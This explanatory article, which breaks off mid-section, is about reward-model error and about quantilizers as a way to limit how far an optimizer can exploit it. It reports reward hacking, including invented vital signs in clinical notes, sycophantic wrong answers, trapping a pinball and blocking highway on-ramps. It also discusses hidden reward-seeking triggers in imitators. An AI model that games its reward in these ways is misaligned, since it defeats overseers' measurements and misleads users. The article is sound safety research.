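# Randomized action selection as a limit on exploiting reward model errors

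## Choosing at random when the reward model may be wrong

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's possible actions, such as a language model's responses or a robot's movements. Developers use it to steer the system towards high-scoring actions because having people judge every action would be too expensive. The score (the learned reward) only approximates what the designers want (the true reward), and an optimizer that always takes the top-scoring action tends to choose actions that the reward model overrates. Choosing partly at random, from a distribution that people already have reason to trust, limits how likely the system is to choose an overrated action, but it also gives up some of the reward the system could have earned with an accurate reward model.

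### Reward models and base policies

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) details the standard method, which assumes that a judge prefers response i to response j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), where r_i and r_j are the responses' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

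The base policy, written π0, is the trusted distribution over actions from which the optimizer starts. For a language model, it is usually the model after it has learned to follow instructions but before reward training. For a robot, it can be a policy that imitates human demonstrations.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for a proxy reward earns less true reward than the base policy. In one test, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Optimizing for average speed produced autonomous cars that blocked the highway on-ramps, which raised the average speed on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In a language-model test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward.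 Optimizing a smaller reward model without any restraint lowered the true score from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16.

### Why the top score is usually too high

This happens even when a reward model's errors don't lean upward. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options the highest averages 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof of the general result. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate,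 and its true value is no higher than the truly best option's true value. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's estimate, which averages zero.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.22. A language model choosing among many similar responses is probably closer to the case where the true values are equal and the overestimate is larger.

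Disappointment is not yet a loss, since the analyst above gives up nothing by picking one worthless option over another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a case where true reward varies too. Let the learned reward equal the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. An action whose learned reward is x above average then has an expected true reward of

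x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

above average. With equal variances, half of each extra point is real. Under these assumptions more optimization always helps, though by less than the scores suggest.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The larger model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and then fell, contrary to the formula. So either the noise did not have the well-behaved distribution that the formula assumes, or the learned rewards contained another kind of error.

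High accuracy on ordinary data is weak protection against choosing an action whose reward the model overestimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple linear model fits randomly collected data almost perfectly, yet none of the gain it predicts for its top choice is real. The data contain few cases near that choice, so a large error there barely changes the average error. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a similar problem in simulated robots. Searching harder for high learned reward cut the true return by up to 76%, while the reward models' accuracy on comparisons not used in training stayed between 0.75 and 0.97.

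### Measuring distance from the base policy

To limit how much an optimizer can exploit an overestimated reward, a designer needs a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π0. The simplest is the density ratio, π(a)/π0(a), which is how many times more likely action a has become. If the base policy picks an action once in 1,000 and the ratio cannot exceed 10, the new policy picks that action at most once in 100, whatever its learned reward. Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of the base policy, impose this kind of cap.

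Two other measures summarize the density ratio over all actions. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under the new policy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π0(a))

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the base policy. It also equals the average ratio under the new policy, minus one:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) · (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)² = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π0(a) − 1

If a base policy chooses evenly among 1,000 actions, a new policy that chooses evenly among 500 of them has a density ratio of 2 on each action it keeps. Its KL divergence from the base policy is ln 2, or 0.69, and its chi-squared divergence is 2 − 1 = 1. The table compares this new policy with two policies that favor a single action.

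| New policy | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice among 500 actions | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| One action with probability 10%, the rest evenly | 100 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| One action for certain | 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |

The 10% policy makes one action 100 times more likely, but its KL divergence from the base policy is still smaller than that of the even choice among 500 actions. Its chi-squared divergence is almost ten times larger than that of the even choice. If the reward model badly overrates the favored action, chi-squared better reflects the danger. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gap by writing both penalties in terms of the logarithm of the density ratio. For large ratios, the KL penalty grows in proportion to that logarithm, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially in it. The difference was small in their language-model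 test, where the best KL penalty reached a true score of 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, with spreads across training runs of 0.27 and 0.07 respectively. KL remained the most common choice in 2026, according to Lambert.

KL divergence also works as a budget, and the amount of preference data limits how much of it is worth spending. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with KL budget K, informed by M comparisons, can gain at most

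σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

over the base policy, where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving further from the base policy cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors instead. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. In experiments with a large reward model supplying the preferences, this square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

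### Three meanings of one corrupted reward value

A reward value is corrupted if the learned reward for an action differs from the true reward, whatever the cause. Guarantees against "one" corruption differ a great deal depending on what counts as one corruption.

An error in the reward model can mean one wrong training label or rating. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, compare datasets that differ in a single entry or a single preference label. Changing one label may shift the scores of many actions after training, usually by a little. If a reward model scores an action by averaging 100 ratings between 0 and 1, replacing one rating moves the score by at most 0.01. If the action has only one rating, the score can move by a full point. The largest change that one entry can cause in any action's score is called the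 sensitivity, Δ. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single person's data, usually depends on this quantity.

A reward model can also be wrong about the reward of a single action, by any amount. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Their formal model limits how many of the robot's possible situations are corrupt, but not how large each error can be. They considered assuming that observed and true reward differ by at most a small amount, but rejected the idea because all of their examples violate it. A guarantee that relies on 100 ratings diluting one bad rating doesn't protect against this fault, because the fault replaces the score itself.

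The error may instead be common to many actions. An error that all actions share equally is harmless because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler likewise found that positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment from picking the highest estimate. A shared error causes problems when it raises the scores of one class of actions relative to the rest.

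Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, produced two errors of this kind. In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes and an automated judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for documented vital signs, including invented ones. The researchers had the judge's scoring rules revised using eight labeled notes from the base model, but few of them showed the problem. After training against the revised judge, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. In the other experiment, users asked quiz questions and said they believed a wrong answer. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%.

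Any protection that limits each action separately is weaker when the reward model makes the same error on many actions. A density-ratio cap of 10 limits an action with a base probability of 0.1% to at most 1%, but a class of actions with a combined base probability of 3.1% can still reach 31%.

### Sensitivity and harm

Sensitivity here means how much a corruption changes the policy's probabilities, not just the scores. It is separate from how bad the resulting policy is, which is a matter of harm. An action's harm is a non-negative quantity that the reward model's score does not include.

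Pure maximization is extremely sensitive to small errors in the learned reward. If two actions have learned rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, an error of 0.002 can move all of the probability from one to the other. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this for systems that act over many steps. When the reward changes by at most d everywhere, the value of the best plan changes by at most d/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, is the discount on future reward. But the best action can still switch abruptly when several are tied or nearly tied. Adding a bonus for randomness to the objective makes the policy change gradually, but somewhat reduces the reward it earns.

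Switching between actions scored 0.500 and 0.501 changes the policy completely, but the loss is only about 0.001 if both actions are harmless and the scores are otherwise right. Conversely, a policy that always takes the most harmful action, whatever the reward model's scores, has zero sensitivity to corrupted rewards. Low sensitivity therefore limits harm only if the policy would have done little harm without the corruption, which depends largely on the base policy and the uncorrupted rewards.

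### An example with 1,000 actions

We can calculate both quantities exactly in a small example. There are 1,000 actions, and the base policy picks each with probability 0.001. Of these, 999 are harmless, and the reward model scores them correctly at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. The remaining action is harmful, with a true reward of 0 and a harm of 1. A corruption sets its learned reward to 1 or, in a more severe version, to 2. As in the robot's shower example, the error is in one action's learned reward.

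Ordinary testing would probably miss this error. The average squared error under the base policy is only 0.001 when the corrupted value is 1, and 0.004 when it is 2. A reviewer who checked 100 actions drawn independently from the base policy would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the harmful one.

If the harmful action were correctly scored 0, a maximizer would pick the action worth 0.999 and do no harm. If the score is corrupted to 1 or 2, the maximizer always picks the harmful action, which earns a true reward of 0 and causes a harm of 1. Raising the corrupted score from 1 to 2 doesn't change the maximizer's choice, because 1 is already higher than 0.999. A rule that weights actions by their scores may respond quite differently to 1 and 2.

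The base policy does not use the scores, so neither corruption affects it. It picks the harmful action once in 1,000 choices, for an expected harm of 0.001. Its expected true reward is about 0.50, half of what the maximizer would earn with correct scores.

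## Quantilizers: sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution

In the 1,000-action example, the maximizer always picks the harmful action, and the base policy earns only half of the available reward. A quantilizer falls between the two. It ranks actions by learned reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base-policy probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of the base policy's distribution.

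Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. The system might cause a crash because its objective doesn't penalize one. People trading by hand seldom crash markets, so a system that picks at random from the better trades people would make is unlikely to cause a crash, even with the same objective.

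### Why harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q

An action above the cutoff gets probability π0(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than π0(a)/q. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm of action a. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

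Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) · h(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The proof does not use the learned reward, so the bound holds no matter how many reward values are corrupted or how large the errors are. The proof does require harm to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

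The bound is useful only if the base policy's expected harm is low enough. For example, if that expected harm is 0.02 and the worst possible harm is 1, then q = 0.01 gives a limit of 2, which is higher than the harm could ever be.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected learned reward of any policy whose expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's under every non-negative harm function.

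To prove this, suppose a policy gives some action a probability above π0(a)/q. If all the harm lay on that action, the policy would exceed the limit. Every qualifying policy must therefore keep each action's probability at or below π0(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most learned reward under these caps because it gives the top-ranked action its full allowance, then the second, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

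The theorem assumes the designer knows only that the harm is non-negative and that the base policy's expected harm is small. A designer who knows more can do better. For example, if the worst errors were always at the very top of the ranking, the designer could skip the top few actions and sample from those just below. But this rule would not help if the harmful actions ranked slightly lower.

### The 1,000 actions with a quantilizer

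With q = 0.01, the quantilizer in the 1,000-action example chooses evenly among the ten highest-scoring actions. If the harmful action's score is corrupted to 1, these are the harmful action and the nine harmless ones worth 0.991 to 0.999. The quantilizer then picks the harmful action with probability 0.1, so expected harm is also 0.1. This is exactly 100 times the base policy's 0.001, so the bound is tight here. Mean true reward is 0.8955.

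Corrupting the harmful action's score to 2 instead of 1 changes nothing, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking and that action already ranks first. But small errors near the cutoff can have an abrupt effect. Raising a harmless action's score from 0.989 to 0.9905 can raise its probability from zero to 0.1, which rules out the strictest form of differential privacy. Still, corrupting one reward value can shift at most π0(a)/q of the quantilizer's total probability, or 10% here, and this cap also limits the harm the change can do.

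The table shows how q affects the result. The "corrupted" column is the same for scores of 1 and 2 and does not subtract harm from true reward.

| q | Probability of the harmful action when corrupted | Mean true reward, corrupted | Mean true reward, correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
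| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the scores are correct, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets more than 99.5% of the maximizer's reward. It comes this close because the example has many harmless actions nearly as good as the best one. In a task where only one action in a million works, sampling from the top 1% would almost always fail.

With the corruption, true reward peaks at q = 0.045 and then falls as q decreases, but the learned reward keeps rising down to q = 0.001. A designer who sees only the learned reward would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism of quantilizers in general, arguing that lowering q seems to improve performance as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

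Choosing q is even harder when a whole class of actions shares an error, because q has to be larger than the base probability of the class to offer any protection. If the judge in Dandapanthula and colleagues' clinical-notes experiment had ranked the 1.6% of base-model notes with the most invented vital signs above all the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have produced only notes from that group.

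### Unmodelled benefits weaken the guarantee

Taylor's bound treats everything the reward model omits as harm, but real actions also have omitted benefits, and these matter. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes the true reward as U(a) + I(a), where U is the learned reward and I is the unmodelled reward. The base policy is a set of human demonstrations, known only to have an average unmodelled reward of at least −k. The rationale is that teachers may leave things out of their instructions, but their behaviour should reflect what they leave out.

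If the unmodelled reward is never positive, it is simply harm with a minus sign, and the 1/q bound gives

expected true reward ≥ E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is the quantilizer's expected learned reward. In the 1,000-action example with a corrupted score of 1, the true reward falls short of the learned reward by an average of 0.001 under the base policy, so k = 0.001. The quantilizer's expected learned reward at q = 0.01 is 0.9955, and the guarantee is 0.9955 − 0.1 = 0.8955. This is exactly the true reward it earns.

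If the unmodelled reward can be as high as some positive number c, the guarantee falls by a further c · (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.01, the extra loss is 0.99. Even an unmodelled benefit this small wipes out the guarantee, because benefits on most of the demonstrated actions can offset a severe harm on a few, so that the demonstrations look fine on average. The quantilizer may then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

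When the unmodelled reward is unbounded in both directions, only an exact copy of the base policy has any guarantee. Suppose the base policy picks each of two actions half the time, and a new policy picks them 60% and 40% of the time. If the first action loses L and the second gains L, the base policy breaks even, but the new policy loses 0.2L on average, and L can be arbitrarily large. Carey proves that the same construction works against every other policy that differs from the base policy, because each must make some action more likely and another less likely.

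In the remaining case, losses are bounded but benefits are not. If no unmodelled loss can exceed c, a maximizer guarantees at least its best learned reward minus c, and imitation guarantees at least the base policy's average learned reward minus k. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts, so quantilizing has no advantage.

Taylor's bound is therefore more or less useful depending on whether ordinary actions have large hidden benefits. They probably don't in a narrow task such as sorting parcels, but they may when a system makes business or political decisions. Taylor recognized this problem. According to MIRI, the original paper shows that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value.

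Carey's theorems also show why randomness matters. Many methods combine imitation with optimization by picking the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of the two. If actions are continuous, as a robot arm's movements are, the base policy gives each exact action a probability of zero. A policy that always picks one action then has an infinite density ratio, so its possible loss is unbounded no matter how much weight the sum gives to imitation.

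### Three experiments with games and a simulated robot

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the fraction q of human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
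| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The penalty in Video Pinball is for wedging the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Carey compared the quantilizers with pure imitation and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy. The methods description gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

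The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. They got high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers got higher true rewards in every task.

The quantilizers compared less favorably with pure imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

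The Video Pinball result is the most surprising, since it is the only one of the three tasks where the unmodelled reward is never positive and the theoretical guarantee applies. But the guarantee does not imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation, and it covers an exact quantilizer rather than a network trained on a sample of demonstrations. Small samples may explain part of the result, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The proxy reward in Video Pinball also showed no clear trend as q fell, so imitating higher-scoring games did not reliably produce higher scores, and a quantilizer that fails to raise even the proxy reward is unlikely to improve on imitation.

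### Repeated decisions

The 1/q bound applies to a single choice. If a system makes ten choices in a row and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, each choice can be up to 10 times as likely as under the base policy, so the whole sequence can be up to 10^10 times as likely. For example, if the base policy picks evenly among ten options at each step, any particular sequence has a probability of one in 10 billion, but the quantilizer picks the top-scoring option every time and produces one sequence with certainty.

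If each choice does separate harm and the harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most ten times the base policy's, but if the harm comes from the combination of choices, the limit is 10^10 times. Taylor described a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The base policy buys or sells at random, so each decision has a density ratio of at most 2. Yet a particular sequence of a million decisions could spell out a dangerous AI program that the base policy would almost never produce.

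Quantilizing the whole sequence at once is the safe alternative, but it yields less reward. For example, suppose there are two separate choices, each with a reward distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, which averages 1.00 in total. Quantilizing each choice with q = 0.125 raises the average total to 1.875, but the density ratio for the pair is 64. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice with the same q keeps the ratio at 8 and yields an average total of 1.67.

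A fixed limit on the total probability ratio between the quantilizer and the trusted distribution restricts each choice more as the number of choices grows. A total ratio of 10, spread evenly over ten choices, allows a ratio of about 1.26 for each. The system can then do little more than avoid the worst fifth of its options at each step.

### Quantilizing over time spent in each state

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy proposed an intermediate approach for finite Markov decision processes. In this standard model of sequential decisions, a system moves among a fixed number of states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Kosoy assumes that harm, like reward, is assigned to individual states and adds up over time, with later moments counting for less.

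Under this assumption, a policy's harm depends only on how much of its time it spends in each state. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s, let d0(s) be the same share for the base policy, and let R(s) be the learned reward. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy maximizes

Σ d(s) · R(s) − w · max over s of d(s)/d0(s)

where w sets how much weight to put on safety. The second term is the worst case over all penalties that have the same average under the base policy, since the most damaging penalty sits entirely on the state whose share has grown the most. If w equals the average amount by which the learned reward overestimates the true reward under the base policy, the whole expression is a lower bound on the true reward.

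The ratio no longer multiplies with each decision. If a robot following the base policy spends 1% of its time near a furnace, a ratio of 5 limits the quantilizing robot to 5%, however many decisions it makes. The solution is no longer a simple top fraction, because the policy has to respect which states lead to which. A robot can't spend all its time in the best rooms if it has to walk through corridors to reach them. Everitt and colleagues also quantilize over states, but use a simpler rule.

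With the usual form of discounting, a quantilizing policy, like an ordinary optimal policy, can choose actions based only on the current state. Unlike an optimal policy, it generally has to choose at random in some states. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. By this measure, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

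The approach needs a complete list of states and a known model of how actions lead from one to another. Whether it accounts for combined harms also depends on how the designer defines a state. To cover the trading program, a state would have to include the full record of past trades, and with a million trades there are 2^1,000,000 possible records. If the designer leaves the record out, the algorithm is efficient, but its guarantee doesn't cover harms caused by combinations of trades.

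### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect maximizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. For q = 0.01, this is about 6.6 bits. Since safety researchers had already found restricting an AI system's output unsatisfactory, the critic judged quantilizers a failure.

A quantilizer and a maximizer with limited output length can do about equally well. Suppose the base policy picks strategies by running random strings of bits as programs. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then comes up about once in 2^n tries, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n will do at least as well as the best strategy of that length. Conversely, suppose strategies are drawn at random from the base policy and put in a numbered list. If the list has a few times 2^n entries, at least one will almost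 certainly be in the top 2^−n fraction of the base distribution, and its number takes about n bits to write. A maximizer that can output only a few more than n bits can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

The equivalence seems right for performance, but the reason to quantilize is the bound on harm, which depends on the base policy as well as the number of bits. Suppose that people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee in half of their attempts. Sampling from the top quarter of those attempts takes 2 bits. If the scores are right, it always produces coffee, with at most four times the expected harm of the people themselves. If the base policy sends random signals to the motors instead, perhaps one attempt in 2^50 makes coffee. Succeeding then takes about 50 bits, and the bound rises to roughly 10^15 times the base policy's expected harm.

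A small amount of optimization may also be more useful than the critic allows. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that optimize an imperfect reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe because doing serious damage takes skill. In their example, a coding agent that acts at random on an energy grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted. They prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. They don't analyze quantilizers, and the right limit is as hard to know in advance as the right q, but their result is a reason not to dismiss a method merely because it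 limits optimization.

The objection is more convincing as a point about computing power. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that samples repeatedly from a language model and keeps one of the best results. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, so 6.6 bits takes about 100 samples and 20 bits about a million. Jermyn concludes that the computing power would probably be better used to run a larger model or train one for longer. One reply pointed out that developers might avoid most of this computation by training a second model on the selected outputs.

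In late 2024, LessWrong's *Quantilization* post index still described quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Where a trusted base policy comes from

Every guarantee so far assumes a base policy whose expected harm is low. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a policy would come from, and nobody has a complete answer. Jermyn suggests prompting a language model to continue the plan of a good and capable person, but the model might instead produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Sampling from a smaller top fraction also favors outputs that are rare under the base policy, which could include plans written as if by a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Overall, Jermyn judges that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it becomes more powerful.

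When the trusted distribution is a model trained to imitate trusted people, an optimizer can stay close to the model without staying close to the people, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their analysis concerns KL penalties, but quantilizers have the same problem. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the model is uncertain and gives it a probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to 0.1. The density ratio relative to the model is then 100, but relative to the people it is infinite, because their probability of taking the action is zero.

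More data may not close the gap between an imitator and the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behavior it has seen, and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs acts like the people until some simple event first happens, then pursues reward regardless of the consequences. If the switch takes n extra bits to describe, this program keeps at least 2^−n times the weight of the program that always acts like the people. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then.

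An optimizer with a density-ratio limit of 2^n could then follow the reward-seeking program with certainty. A single choice with q = 0.01 allows only 6.6 extra bits, and a real program of this kind would probably need far more, so the choice should be fairly safe from it. A hundred separate choices of this kind allow 664 bits in total, which might be enough for the program.

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that requests help from a person whenever its prediction of what the trusted people would do is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version cannot be computed, and they had no practical approximation to test.

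*Embedded Agency* notes another problem, which is that a quantilizer able to build other AI systems has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI's announcement offers a partial answer. If the base policy would hardly ever hand a task to a maximizer, the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either, because quantilizing raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. This works much less well if the base policy imitates machine learning engineers, whose job includes building optimizers, than if it imitates, say, accountants.

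## A gridworld with one corrupted reward

A quantilizer needs a base policy that people have reason to trust. Everitt and colleagues asked what randomization can achieve without one, when a system can rely only on its reward readings and some are wrong. They proved a limit on the loss, then ran an experiment in a small simulated world with one corrupted reward value.

### When any reward could be wrong

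Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function to the standard model of sequential decisions. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the function turns this into the reward the agent observes, which corresponds to the learned reward. In most states the true and observed rewards are equal. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, the robot observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. The function never changes, so the robot gets the same false reading on every visit.

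The measure of performance is regret, or how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew the true rewards from the start. The results below concern average regret per step over the long run, in the worst environment the agent might face. This average ranges from 0 to 1.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each environment with a twin in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the twins apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it averages g per step in the first, it averages 1 − g in the second. Let M and m be the best and worst averages possible in the first environment. The best possible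 in the twin is then 1 − m, and the two regrets add up to

(M − g) + ((1 − m) − (1 − g)) = M − m

At least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. For the house robot, this means that high readings in the shower or from baking cakes might be false, and the readings don't show which.

### Limiting the number of errors, not their size

To get a positive result, Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt. Their q differs from the quantilizer's fraction, and their δ, a reward threshold, differs from the δ in differential privacy. Each error can still be as large as the one in the shower. Laidlaw and colleagues also set no limit on the size of errors, because the proxy and true rewards in their test environments could differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

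Other researchers assume a limit on how often readings are wrong. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a simulation with 25 states in which an adversary shifts the reward by −10,000 at some time steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error, made large errors, but a robust version stayed close to the correct values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) likewise assumes that each reading has a fixed probability of being corrupt. Most readings from any state are then correct, and a robust average can discount the rest. A robust average would not help the robot in the shower, where every reading is false.

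Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't by itself protect an agent that settles on one favorite state. Its regret can reach 0.999 with as few as two corrupt states among 1,000. This applies both to an agent that maximizes observed reward and to a more careful one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards. Once the careful agent has seen every state, it nearly always prefers one of them. But the same observations are consistent with a world in which that state is really the worst and the worst-looking state is the best.

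### The regret bound

The quantilizing agent in the paper moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Its base distribution is uniform over the states.

The bound also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. For every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more. For example, at least half of the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have a true reward of 0.9 or more.

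Let |S| be the number of states. In the worst case, all q corrupt states pass the threshold and are worth nothing. At least (1 − δ)|S| states pass, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most q/((1 − δ)|S|). Otherwise it earns at least δ per step. Since no agent can earn more than 1,

regret ≤ 1 − δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising δ improves the states that the agent can choose from but leaves fewer honest ones to hide the corrupt ones among. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

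regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.968 and regret is at most about 0.06. Roughly half of this loss comes from accepting states worth only δ, and the other half from the 3.2% chance of choosing a corrupt state. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the fraction of corrupt states. It is 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.02 when 0.01% are, so reducing it by a factor of about ten requires a hundredfold reduction in corrupt states.

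The earlier example with 1,000 actions fits these assumptions almost exactly if we treat each action as a state. When the harmful action's score is corrupted to 1, it passes the threshold along with 31 harmless actions. The agent picks the harmful action with probability 1/32 and earns an average true reward of 0.95, about 0.05 less than a maximizer with correct scores would earn.

Randomizing helps here because the errors are in the states an optimizer would choose. If the corruption were spread at random among the high-scoring states, always choosing the same one would be just as good on average. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first prevents an adversary from supplying a list that sorts slowly.

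The assumptions are demanding, and the paper acknowledges that an agent usually can't earn high reward by staying in one state, except in toy problems and one-step choices. The bound also excludes harm during exploration, because a finite period of exploration has no effect on a long-run average. The agent visits every state at least once, including any dangerous ones.

### Why softmax fails

Many reinforcement learning agents already choose actions partly at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, which is also a method of private selection. Everitt and colleagues built a case where neither kind of randomness helps.

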